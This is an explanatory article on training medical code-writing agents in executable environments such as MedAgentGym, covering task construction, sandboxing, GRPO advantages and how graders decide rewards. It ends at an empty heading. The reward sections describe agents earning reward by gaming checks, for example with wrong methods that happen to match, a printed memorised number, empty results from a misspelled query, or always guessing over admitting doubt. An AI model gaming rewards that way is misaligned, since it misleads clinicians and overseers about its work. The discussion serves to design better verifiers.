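# Training medical agents on executable tasks: what it improves and how the reward is defined

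## What is a training environment for medical agents that write code?

A training environment for medical agents is a set of clinical or biomedical tasks, along with the data, software tools and scoring rule used to train a language model on them. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and an automatic check marks the result right or wrong. Developers use those marks to adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. The approach combines two older lines of work: language models that query hospital databases, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical score on its own attempts.

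Suppose a researcher wants to know how many patients in a hospital database had a blood potassium below 3.0 and were then prescribed potassium chloride during the same admission. The request and its numbers are invented, but the tables come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records for 38,597 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The data come from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files in which a hospital keeps a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and notes.

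The model first requests the list of tables and columns. It then writes a short Python program that searches the laboratory table for rows named "potassium". The program crashes because that table identifies each test by a number and has no column of test names. After receiving the error message, the model finds the right number in a separate dictionary table and rewrites the search. The second program runs and prints 0. That is implausible for an intensive-care unit, so the model checks the drug column and finds that the program searched for "Potassium Chloride" while the table has the name in lowercase. A third program ignores capitalization, matches laboratory results to prescriptions by admission number, drops prescriptions that came before the blood sample and counts each patient once. It prints 41, which the model submits as its answer.

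An *agent* is a language model that works this way, acting over several steps and seeing the result of each. Its *policy* is its current way of choosing the next action, formally a probability distribution over possible actions given everything that has happened so far. Training changes the policy. A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, which here includes the request, the three programs, the error message, the false zero and the final 41. The *training environment* is everything the agent works with or is constrained by, including the tables, the Python interpreter, any limit on time or number of steps, and the scoring rule.

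That rule needs a stored *reference answer* and a *verifier*, which is a program or another model that compares the agent's answer with the reference. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), an environment with about 72,000 biomedical tasks, defines the check as a function that returns 1 if the output of the agent's code equals the reference output and 0 if it does not. The returned number is the *reward*, and because a fixed check produces it, it is a *verifiable reward*. It is also an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final answer, so the crash and the false zero do not lower it. A *process reward* would depend on the steps as well.

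If the reference answer is 41, the attempt gets a reward of 1. If the agent had stopped at its second program, it would have gotten 0, even though the code ran without errors. The verifier only compares the two numbers, without evaluating the medical reasoning. Whoever prepared the reference answer had already decided such questions as whether a prescription dated the same day as the sample counts as coming after it, and an agent that decides differently fails the task.

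### Which medical problems suit code

Xu and colleagues caution that by "coding" they mean programming. In hospitals, medical coding usually means assigning standard codes to a patient's stay, often for billing, such as those of ICD-9, a classification of diagnoses and procedures. The two are related, since an agent that looks for patients with a given diagnosis often has to find the ICD-9 code for that diagnosis in the database first.

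Retrieving information from patient records is the clearest case for having an agent write code. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) answers questions about hospital records by writing Python. In its MIMIC-III question set, tables average 81,000 rows and each question draws on about two and a half tables on average. That is too much data to paste into a prompt, but a program can filter it easily. When asked for the total amount of a drug a patient had received, an agent that could only call one tool at a time repeated the same loading and filtering steps for each of the patient's admissions, while EHRAgent wrote a loop. When Shi and colleagues replaced EHRAgent's code with plans in ordinary language but kept the tools and their error messages, the share of MIMIC-III questions it answered correctly fell from 58.97% to 24.55%.

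Arithmetic and statistics suit code for a different reason. A risk score or a clinical trial's sample size comes from a formula, which an interpreter applies without calculation errors. The agent still has to pick the right formula and find the right inputs in the patient's notes, and it can get either wrong.

Much of medicine depends on information that isn't recorded anywhere a program can read it. Taking a history means getting unrecorded information from a person who may not know which details matter. A patient's preference between, say, a longer life and fewer hospital days isn't stored as a value that a program can look up. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents by Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the general difficulty as partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only indirect and incomplete evidence of the patient's condition. Any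 gaps in that evidence also affect the results of a query. In the prompt for eICU, a database drawn from many American intensive-care units, Shi and colleagues tell the model that some units lacked the interface for sending certain measurements, so the data can be missing even where staff took the measurement. A query can therefore count the rows correctly and still miscount the patients who were measured.

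### Four ways to train the agent

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate selected trajectories. Developers collect attempts that passed the verifier, often from a stronger model, and adjust the model being trained until it assigns high probability to the same actions in the same situations. The reward only determines which attempts are included. SFT is simple and stable, but it doesn't train the model on its own mistakes.

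**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains on stored pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the policy from drifting too far. Xu and colleagues paired the final, successful code of an attempt with the faulty code that came before it. In the potassium example, the third program would be the preferred response and the first the rejected one. They class DPO as reinforcement learning, which can be misleading because a DPO update uses stored responses and does not score new attempts.

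**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** learns from fresh attempts. The current policy tries a task, the verifier returns a reward, and a second network, the value function or critic, estimates the expected reward. The *advantage* is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes the tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's output) in an attempt more likely if the attempt did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. If *r* is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability and *A* is the advantage, PPO maximises the smaller of *rA* and the same product with *r* held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain, which limits how far a single lucky attempt can move the policy.

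**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a variant of PPO that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for a mathematics model. It saves memory by dropping the critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average takes the place of the critic's estimate. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *R*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

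and every token the agent wrote in that attempt gets the same value. The limit on step size stays, and the standard version adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Suppose the agent tries the potassium question four times and submits 41, 0, 0 and 57. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. Software that divides by one fewer gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The program that returned 57 may have differed from the right one by a single date condition, but that attempt gets the same score as the two that returned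 0. In the successful attempt, the query that crashed and the query that worked both get +1.73.

| Attempts passed, of four | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The agent learns nothing from the groups in the first and last rows. When all four attempts earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards don't change the policy. *DAPO* (2025), a later training system, discards such groups and keeps sampling tasks until it has a full batch of mixed ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this tends to throw away very hard and very easy tasks and tilts training toward those of middling difficulty, and simple arithmetic supports this. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail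 all four attempts about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), and one that solves a task nine times in ten will pass all four just as often. On a task it solves half the time, only one group in eight will have four identical results. Learning therefore concentrates on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. An untrained agent that fails nearly everything has few of those, which is one good reason to start with SFT before reinforcement learning.

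Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts get the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share *p* of attempts passing, the advantage of a pass is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so a single pass among sixteen attempts gets +3.87. This is useful if that attempt solved the task correctly, but a wrong program that happened to print the stored number would get the same advantage.

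### From prompted agents to training environments

EHRAgent (Shi et al., 2024) used GPT-4 without further training and gave it descriptions of the tables, a set of tools and four worked examples. The agent wrote code, ran it and revised it for up to ten steps. After an error, a separate prompt had the model name the most probable cause before it tried again. One task, similar in form to the potassium example, was to count the patients who were prescribed aspirin within two months of a venous catheter procedure. The agent correctly answered 58.97% of the questions on MIMIC-III, 53.10% on eICU and 69.70% on TREQS, which has a simpler table layout. The best competing method on each dataset reached roughly 40%.

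Two further results from that work bear on what a reward should measure. On MIMIC-III, the agent's code ran to the end for 85.86% of questions, but for about 27% of questions the agent gave a wrong answer with no error message. Shi and colleagues note that an admitted failure is generally preferable in a clinic. The agent also kept a memory of past solutions to use as examples. When the researchers stored every solution that ran, instead of only the correct ones, the share of programs that ran rose to 90.05%, but the share of correct answers fell to 53.24%. No weights changed in this experiment, but it suggests that rewarding code for running during training could produce more code that runs without producing more correct answers.

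A second line of work trained models on medical questions whose answers a program or a model could check. Xu and colleagues cite HuatuoGPT-o1, from late 2024, which was trained using PPO with a medical verifier, and Med-RLVR, from early 2025, which applied reinforcement learning to a small base model. Such models reason in text, and neither skill with exam questions nor long reasoning seems to carry over to working with databases. In Xu and colleagues' tests, HuatuoGPT-o1 solved 4.99% of the MIMIC-III tasks, while the general-purpose model it was trained from solved 13.08%.

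Executable environments followed in 2025. Xu and colleagues present MedAgentGym as the first publicly available one for medical reasoning through code. Each task has a database or dataset behind it, and an interpreter returns errors to the agent. In the first version of the paper, they trained agents with SFT and DPO and left PPO and GRPO for later. The conference version of *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports both offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored trajectories, and online reinforcement learning, which uses fresh ones, and now describes its field of application as biomedical data science. In a survey of medical agents from the same year, Zhu and colleagues still call building richer clinical environments the "least explored lever" for improving these agents.

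## How is a clinical problem turned into a task that can be run?

MedAgentGym is built from twelve existing datasets and contains few newly written problems. Xu and colleagues put every entry into one common form, so that an agent can run code on it and a program can check the result. This produced 72,413 task instances, each consisting of a question and its reference answer. The instances fall into 129 categories by type of question. For example, all the tasks that call for the same medical calculator form one category. Eight of the datasets, with 40,142 tasks, are for training and internal testing. The other four, with 32,271 tasks, are out-of-distribution, meaning they are kept out of training and used to test whether an agent's skills carry over.

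### What the agent has to do

| Kind of work | Training and internal tests | External tests only | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query or update patient records | MIMIC-III (10,440), TREQS (9,984), eICU (6,824), MedAgentBench (542) | EHR-SeqSQL (26,863), EHRCon (4,205) | 58,858 | 81.3% |
| Calculate | MedCalcBench (11,100) | N-PowerAI (1,200) | 12,300 | 17.0% |
| Write bioinformatics or data-analysis code | BioCoder (1,138), BioDSBench (99) | – | 1,237 | 1.7% |
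| Build a predictive model | EHRSHOT (15) | MIMIC-Extract (3) | 18 | 0.02% |

Xu and colleagues classify MedAgentBench as data science, although its agent reads and updates patient records. They classify N-PowerAI as bioinformatics, although its tasks are sample-size calculations.

The potassium question is a typical record query. The MIMIC-III and eICU questions come from an earlier dataset, EHRSQL, which collected questions from 222 hospital staff members and had programmers write the matching database queries. The agent searches extracts that each hold fewer than 1,000 patients, while the full MIMIC-III has about 46,500, of whom 38,597 are adults. EHRCon is unusual in this group because the agent gets a hospital admission and a medical term, and has to count the places where the clinical notes contradict the tables.

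In a MedCalcBench task, the agent reads a patient note and calculates a risk score, a dose or another derived value. In an invented example, the note describes a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The agent has to use the Cockcroft-Gault formula to calculate his creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function. It finds his age, weight and creatinine in the note, recalls the formula and writes a line of code that computes (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4), which is 50 mL per minute.

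BioCoder tasks come from real bioinformatics software. One task is to write a Python function named `add_exchange_rxns`, which takes a graph of biochemical reactions and adds exchange reactions to it. In BioDSBench, the agent has to reproduce an analysis from a published biomedical study.

The prediction tasks are the most open-ended. For MIMIC-Extract, the agent receives hourly laboratory values and writes a program that trains a model to predict, for instance, whether a patient will die in the hospital or stay longer than three days. The agent has no reference program to imitate. It submits a file with one prediction per patient, and the score is the share that are correct. The prompt includes a warning that a score reached by guessing, or without machine learning, will not count.

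The datasets differ greatly in size. EHR-SeqSQL supplies 37% of all tasks and predictive modeling about one in 4,000, so most of the 72,000 tasks are database questions. The categories are distributed differently, with 55 of the 129 in MedCalcBench. For their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a lighter version of 11,997 tasks, made by sampling the large datasets evenly within each category. MIMIC-III keeps 552 training tasks in this version, and EHRSHOT still has its 15. Their average score gives each of the eight internal datasets equal weight, so one EHRSHOT task affects the average as much as about 70 of MedCalcBench's 1,046 test tasks.

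Three of the four external datasets are also closer to the training data than the term "out-of-distribution" implies. EHR-SeqSQL, EHRCon and MIMIC-Extract all draw on MIMIC-III, so their records come from the same hospital as much of the training data. EHR-SeqSQL even has the same 17 tables as the MIMIC-III training questions, but its questions come in sequences, so the agent has to keep track of earlier ones. The fourth dataset, N-PowerAI, contains no patient records.

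### From dataset entry to runnable task

A finished task has a problem description, a reference answer and, if the agent needs them, data files. The MedAgentGym documentation describes entries with an identifier, a question and an answer. Database tasks come with the tables, and prediction tasks come with prepared features and labels. The answer field contains no code, even when the original dataset included it, because the developers wanted agents to find their own solutions.

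Xu and colleagues obtained reference answers differently for each source. For the database questions, they stored the original query and its result, and dropped questions whose query returned nothing. Where a dataset supplied only a reference program, they ran the program and stored its output. Comparing outputs is more reliable than comparing code, because two correct programs can be written differently and print the same result. For MedAgentBench, they ran the supplied solutions on its record server and stored the results.

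BioCoder needed more repair. Its test portion was complete, but its training portion lacked test cases and the surrounding code that a function needs to run. Xu and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, write both from the reference functions, and they kept only the items that ran without errors in an interpreter. This filter removes broken tests, but it can let through weak tests that a wrong function would also pass.

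Each MedCalcBench entry included a step-by-step solution, which Xu and colleagues removed, leaving the agent only the note and the question. If the agent could see the steps, the kidney example would only require copying a formula and filling in numbers.

N-PowerAI had the opposite problem of too few entries. Its tasks ask how many participants a clinical trial needs, or how likely a trial of a given size is to detect an effect (its statistical power). Xu and colleagues expanded each original a hundredfold by replacing one attribute with a random value from a permitted range and recalculating the answer. Suppose a trial compares mean blood pressure in two groups, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 mmHg at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation is

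$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

participants per group, where σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference. That gives 63. If the standard deviation changes to 12, the answer becomes 91, and there is a second task. This makes it hard to succeed by memorizing an answer, but it adds no new statistics. At a hundred variants each, the 1,200 tasks come from only 12 originals.

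Each dataset also has a standard prompt that helps turn a question into a task. The MIMIC-III prompt lists all 17 tables with their columns and explains what the dictionary tables are for. An agent that used this information would have avoided the first crash in the potassium example. The MedCalcBench prompt specifies a program that prints only the final value, so the verifier has a single value to compare.

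### Keeping test tasks apart from training tasks

When a dataset was already split, Xu and colleagues merged the training and validation sets and kept the original test set for testing. For datasets without a split, they report randomly assigning half of the tasks to training and half to testing. BioDSBench matches this rule, with 50 training tasks and 49 test tasks, but MedAgentBench (433 and 109) and N-PowerAI (960 and 240) have about four training tasks for every test task.

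EHRSHOT is a special case because it uses the same 15 tasks for training and testing, with different patients in each. A good score there means the agent's program predicts well for new patients, but it doesn't show whether the agent could handle a prediction problem it had never practiced on.

To catch leaks between the training and test sets, Xu and colleagues searched for runs of ten consecutive words that appear in both. This search finds copied text but can miss paraphrases. For example, a training question might ask how many patients received potassium chloride after a low potassium result, while a test question asks for the number of people given that drug once their potassium had dropped. The two share no run of ten words, though nearly the same program answers both. Questions made from a template have the opposite problem. Two N-PowerAI variants may be identical except for one number,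 so a strict search would flag almost all of them. Xu and colleagues do not report how many tasks the search removed or how they treated variants of the same template.

### The sandbox and its loop

Every task runs in a Docker container, a package that holds a program's files and software and keeps them separate from the rest of the computer. Xu and colleagues install the necessary biomedical libraries in advance. A model that writes code will sooner or later write something destructive, and the container confines the damage to one attempt. The container also keeps patient data in one place. Containers don't interfere with one another, so many attempts can run in parallel, which suits GRPO's groups of attempts.

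The agent has four types of action:

- *Request information* retrieves data from a source such as the patient records.
- *Terminal* installs missing software or manages files inside the container.
- *Run code* executes the agent's Python program and returns the output.
- *Debug* turns an error message into an explanation in ordinary language.

At each turn the agent writes its action as structured text, a parser reads it, the container runs it, and the result joins the history that the agent sees on its next turn. When a program crashes, a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the error message as an explanation. Xu and colleagues give an example from the `add_exchange_rxns` task. The agent's first program called `text_type` as an operation of the graph object, which has no such operation. After reading the explanation, the agent called `text_type` as a separate function.

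This second model, a commercial one, is part of the training environment because the agent learns to repair its code from the model's explanations. In a system that returns only Python's raw error messages, the agent would get a kind of feedback it saw less of in training.

An attempt may last at most 15 turns and use at most 120 seconds of running time. The agent can read up to 32,768 tokens at a time and write up to 8,192 per turn. The turn limit looks sufficient, as the successful attempts that Xu and colleagues collected for training took 9.25 turns on average. The time limit probably constrains some tasks more than others, since two minutes is plenty for a table lookup but leaves little time to train a predictive model on thousands of patients. When Xu and colleagues gave a sample of the tasks to doctoral-level engineers, the engineers took an average of 7.4 minutes on a MIMIC-III question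 and 37 minutes on an EHRSHOT task.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often each action occurred in the trajectories they sampled. The figures are percentages of all actions on a dataset, rounded to whole numbers.

| Dataset | Run code | Request information | Debug | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 27 | 72 | under 1 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III | 29 | 71 | under 1 | 0 |
| TREQS | 36 | 64 | under 1 | 0 |
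| EHRSHOT | 59 | 0 | 40 | under 1 |
| MedCalcBench | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| BioDSBench | 88 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| BioCoder | 96 | 0 | 4 | under 1 |
| MedAgentBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the three sets of database questions, the agent makes roughly two requests for information for every program it runs. Most of the effort goes into locating the data and learning the names used in the tables. The agent hardly ever debugs. One likely reason is that mistakes in a query tend to produce no error message for the debugging action to explain, as with the false zero in the potassium example.

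In EHRSHOT, by contrast, two actions in five are debugging, which is unsurprising for programs that load several files, train a model and write predictions in a fixed format. BioDSBench is the only dataset where the agent makes noticeable use of the terminal, mostly to install specialized packages.

Xu and colleagues summarize the table by saying that structured tasks, in which they include MedCalcBench, consist mainly of data retrieval, at just over 50% of actions. That average combines three datasets at 64 to 72% with MedCalcBench at zero, because its agent already has the patient note in its prompt. MedAgentBench also shows zero retrieval, but its agent does look things up from inside its Python programs, and those lookups count as running code.

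### Who may use the records

Seven of the twelve datasets, containing about four fifths of all tasks, have special terms of access. Six of them, including MIMIC-III and eICU, are on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Their records no longer include patients' names, but researchers still need credentials and a signed data use agreement. The seventh, EHRSHOT, is available from Stanford under similar terms. Most of the calculation and bioinformatics tasks have open licenses.

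The PhysioNet agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including online services. An agent that runs on a company's servers receives whatever its queries return, so an ordinary experiment with a commercial model could break the agreement. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure service, and only after opting out of the review process that lets the provider's staff read what users send. For the same reason, their comparison includes no commercial models from other companies. The restriction also strengthens their case for training small open models, which a hospital can run on its own machines.

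Xu and colleagues call MedAgentGym publicly available, but that applies to the code, not the prepared data. According to the documentation, a script downloads the data from a private repository, and anyone who wants to train on the hospital records has to get permission first. Stored trajectories also need careful handling, because those from MIMIC-III or eICU can contain rows from a patient's record.

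### Reaching the record through a server or a screen

MedAgentGym mostly gives the agent tables to search. In a working hospital record system, staff also place orders and write notes, and some environments imitate such a system more closely.

MedAgentBench is the best known of them, and its Stanford developers built it for evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes the aim as making sure an agent can do what a doctor would do in an electronic record. The agent works with a simulated record server that follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health data over the web. A GET request reads from the record, for example to retrieve a patient's latest magnesium level. A POST request adds to it, for example to place an order.

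The original benchmark has 300 test tasks and no training set. Xu and colleagues included 542 tasks in ten categories and split them so that some could be used for training. They also required the agent to send its requests through a Python program it writes, instead of writing them directly, and then report the answers it found and the content of any order it placed. This lets the task run in the same loop as a database question or a kidney calculation, but it also makes the task somewhat different from the original, because an agent could fail by writing faulty Python around a sensible order.

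*PhysicianBench* (2026) keeps the FHIR record but replaces free-form requests with 14 defined tool calls. Some, such as searching for laboratory results, only read the record, and others, such as creating a medication request, change it. The agent never sees the whole record, so it has to learn about the patient through successive calls. This benchmark is also for evaluation, and its 100 tasks are whole workflows graded at a series of clinical checkpoints.

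Doctors and nurses use the record through a screen, not by sending FHIR requests. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedCUA-Bench*, point out that clinicians spend much of each shift in the record and related software, and they test agents that see only screenshots. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedUIGym*, built an environment of this kind for training as well as evaluation. It has 15,739 tasks from 17 sources, including the MIMIC-III, eICU and TREQS questions that MedAgentGym also uses. The agent clicks, types and scrolls in a simulated hospital record and gets a new screenshot after each round of actions, for up to 100 turns. Every task starts with a fresh copy of the record, so an order placed in one attempt cannot affect the next. The verifier checks the final answer, an exported table or the agent's change to the chart.

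MedUIGym also offers direct access to the same records by database query or FHIR request, so it can be used to compare direct and on-screen access, which MedAgentGym cannot. Qiao and colleagues gave the open model GLM-5.3-Flash 601 tasks through both routes, with the same scoring criteria. It solved 173 of them only with direct access and 81 only through the screen. On the sources that supply training tasks, its average score was 64.7 with direct access and 44.7 on screen. Moving from direct access to the screen lowered success from 64.7% to 5.9% on EHR-Complex, which asks for groups of patients across many admissions, but raised it from 53.3% to 80.0% on MedAgentBench.

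The clinical problem was the same in each pair, so much of what these scores measure is skill at operating a particular interface. A database query sets all its conditions at once, while an agent using the screen sets them one at a time and has to notice which filters are still active from an earlier search. In one task about a patient's contraceptive history, direct access returned implant records going back to 2012. The agent using the screen was also looking for the full history, but it searched for the drug mestranol while a filter for 2018 to 2020 was still on. It later cleared the dates but never repeated the search, and its answer received the same score as the one from direct access.

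## How does the environment decide that an answer earns a reward?

MedAgentGym's basic rule is an exact match between the program's output and the stored answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(D) = y^{*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*f* is the agent's program, *D* is the data in the container, and *y*\* is the reference answer. A nearly correct answer earns no partial credit.

The verifier compares outputs because two correct programs may share almost no code, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always return the same result. Comparing outputs is a weaker test than equivalence, because equivalent programs agree on every possible database and the verifier checks only one.

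### The rule for each kind of task

Xu and colleagues use exact match wherever a task has a definite stored answer, and accuracy for predictive models.

| Kind of task | What the agent submits | What the verifier compares it with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record query | The value or list its program prints | The result of the reference query | 0 or 1 |
| Medical calculation | One number | The stored value | 0 or 1 |
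| Bioinformatics function | A Python function | Expected outputs for prepared inputs | 0 or 1 |
| Record server | Values it looked up and the content of any order | The result of running the supplied solution | 0 or 1 |
| Predictive model | A file with one prediction per patient | The true outcomes | Share correct, from 0 to 1 |

A function has no output until it is called, so the verifier runs the agent's function on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Programmers call this a unit test. How much the test proves depends on which inputs are used.

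Accuracy is a weak measure when one outcome is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die in the hospital. A program that predicts survival for everyone scores 0.90. A program that identifies 8 of the 10 deaths and raises 15 false alarms scores 0.83, although a doctor would learn far more from it. The prompt's ban on guessing doesn't solve this, because a properly trained model can also predict survival for everyone.

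The accuracy figures also include failures unrelated to prediction. On MIMIC-Extract, where most of the questions are yes-or-no, GPT-4.1 averaged 10.41%, which is worse than random guessing, while engineers recruited by Xu and colleagues reached 94% on three tasks. Most of the shortfall probably comes from attempts that never produced a readable file of predictions, so scores on these tasks can rise because more programs ran to the end, even if the predictions are no better.

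### False passes and false fails

Consider an invented database with three patients and one prescription each.

| Patient | Drug |
|---|---|
| A | potassium chloride |
| B | potassium chloride |
| C | aspirin |

A false pass occurs when a program's answer is correct but its method is wrong in general. For example, the task may be to count the patients who have a prescription, in a database where three patients have one each. A correct program counts distinct patients and a faulty one counts rows in the prescription table, but both print 3 and earn a reward of 1. If one patient then gets a second drug, the faulty program prints 4, although the correct answer is still 3. In a real hospital, where most patients receive several drugs, the faulty program would be wrong nearly every time.

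A false fail occurs when a correct answer earns no reward. Suppose the question is what share of the patients received potassium chloride. The reference query rounds to two decimals and returns 0.67, while the agent's program prints 0.6667. The agent gets 0 under a literal comparison, as it would for "67%". The developers can prevent this by specifying the number of decimals in the question or by having the verifier accept small differences. However, a tolerance also lets some wrong answers pass, which matters most in medical calculation.

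Both errors affect what the agent learns. If four attempts print 0.67, 0.6667, 0.33 and 0.33, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The second attempt used the right method, but training discourages it as much as the two wrong ones, so the agent is partly learning a rounding convention.

False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are truly correct, *a* the chance that a wrong attempt passes and *b* the chance that a correct one fails. The share of passing attempts that deserve their reward is

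$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

If *a* is 2% and *b* is 10%, an agent that is right 60% of the time has correct solutions in 98.5% of its passing attempts. For an agent that is right only 5% of the time, that share drops to about 70%, so nearly a third of the trajectories selected as good examples for SFT contain a wrong solution. These error rates are invented, but the share falls as the agent's accuracy falls for any fixed values of *a* and *b* above zero.

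Xu and colleagues do not estimate either rate for MedAgentGym. Their engineers matched the stored answer on 20 of 28 questions from MIMIC-III, eICU and TREQS. Some of the eight mismatches were surely the engineers' mistakes, but others may have come from reasonable readings of a vague question, and the reported totals don't separate the two.

False passes on database questions are fairly easy to catch. The environment's builders kept the reference query along with its result, so they could run that query and the agent's final program on a second copy of the database with some rows added or removed, then compare the results. In the example above, one extra prescription is enough to make the two programs return different answers. This check would also catch a program that just prints a number the agent had seen earlier.

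### Checking an order instead of an answer

When a MedAgentBench task asks for a lookup, the check compares the returned value with the correct one. For an order, a grader inspects the POST request itself, including its *payload*, the structured text that specifies details such as the patient, drug and dose.

In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) audited the graders of the original benchmark and its successor, then built a corrected version. They work at Centific, which sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing ones need repair. However, they describe the faults specifically enough for others to check.

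The verifier is a 1,340-line program covering 20 types of task. It reads the same record the agent used, determines what the protocol requires for that patient, and checks the payload the agent sent. For example, if the protocol calls for potassium replacement below 3.5 mEq/L, a patient at 2.8 needs a correctly specified order, while a patient at 4.2 needs none. The server returns a message that it accepted the agent's request but never stores the order, so the record doesn't change.

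MedAgentGym checks orders less directly, through the agent's own report of them in its final answer. As Xu and colleagues describe the check, a program that wrote the right order but never sent it could still pass.

*PhysicianBench* gives every task a fresh server and checks the state of the record after the agent finishes. This kind of check can detect that the server refused an order or that the agent placed it twice. It requires a server that really changes and must be reset after every attempt, which adds work when training takes thousands of attempts.

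Payload checks are especially prone to false fails because a payload has many fields. Mantravadi and colleagues found three graders that enforced conventions the task description never mentioned. One convention required the route by which a patient takes a drug to be plain text. The FHIR standard defines that field as a structured object, so an agent could fail by following the standard. Clinically correct answers failed systematically when they were in a format the grader didn't accept, and the remedy was to add the missing instructions to the task.

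Another grader checked whether the agent correctly decided if a patient was due for a follow-up CT scan. It measured the interval up to the computer's current date, although the records stop in 2023. In runs in 2025 or 2026, the grader therefore wrongly required an order for 4 of the 30 patients. Mantravadi and colleagues changed the grader to always use 13 November 2023 as the current date.

The format of an agent's requests can affect its score more than anything else, and medical knowledge cannot explain any of the following differences. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 78.7% of tasks through the original testing software. The same software rejected 443 of 554 responses from a model listed as Claude 4.6 because of their format, and the model scored 27.6%. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 through the different request format they used for training, with the same record functions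 behind it, it produced a passing attempt on only about 16% of the training tasks.

Some requirements are harder to classify. An order for intravenous magnesium passes only with one particular National Drug Code, an American product number that identifies the manufacturer and package as well as the drug. The check is partly realistic, because an order without a valid code might also fail in a real hospital. But it would also reject an equivalent product from another manufacturer, which would have a different code and treat the patient just as well.

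Mantravadi and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a sum of several parts:

- 1.0 if the order or answer passes the grader
- 0.10 or 0.25 as partial credit for the right type of request and a sound structure
- −0.15 for placing an order when the patient needs none
- −0.20 for finishing without using any tool

Partial credit gives an agent that has never placed a perfect order something to learn from. Because any order earns a little credit, the agent would learn to order something for every patient if there were no −0.15 penalty for an unneeded order. Mantravadi and colleagues acknowledge that these are design choices, and they involve medical judgment. For example, the penalty is the same for an unneeded flu vaccine as for unneeded potassium, though too much potassium can stop the heart.

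### When the right answer is that there is none

Xu and colleagues were right to drop database questions whose reference query returned nothing, because broken programs often return nothing too. The potassium program, for example, returned nothing because it searched for the drug under the wrong capitalization. If the stored answer were an empty list, an agent could earn the reward by misspelling a drug name.

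The drawback is that the agent gets little practice in recognizing questions it can't answer. EHRSQL, the source of the MIMIC-III and eICU questions, deliberately includes some that its databases can't answer, which a system must recognize and decline. MedAgentGym's filter presumably removes these too, since they have no result to store.

Suppose a doctor asks which drugs a patient is allergic to. The eICU data include an allergy table, but the 17 MIMIC-III tables don't, although a few past reactions may appear among the diagnosis codes. An agent working with MIMIC-III should reply that the record doesn't have enough information to answer. If it has learned that every question can be answered from the tables, it may search the diagnosis codes, find nothing and report that the patient has no allergies.

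Some tasks remain in which the correct result is to find nothing or do nothing. A query that counts patients returns 0 when there are none, and the filter can keep such questions because 0 is a value. In one MedAgentBench question about a patient's latest magnesium level, the agent should answer −1 if nobody measured it in the past 24 hours. Other MedAgentBench tasks require an order only if the patient meets a condition, and some patients don't. These tasks teach the agent to report that it found no matching rows or that no treatment is due, which is different from recognizing that the data cannot answer the question.

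The exact-match rule itself also discourages admitting doubt. An honest "I could not determine this" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points, an abstention earns 0 and a correct answer still earns 1. An agent that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) from answering, which is positive only if

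$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With *c* at 0, as in MedAgentGym, the agent maximizes its expected reward by always answering. With *c* at 1, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and with *c* at 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. Choosing *c* means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on what the doctor would do with a wrong answer. The choice would affect many attempts, judging by how often EHRAgent gave a wrong answer with no error message.

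### Tests written by a model

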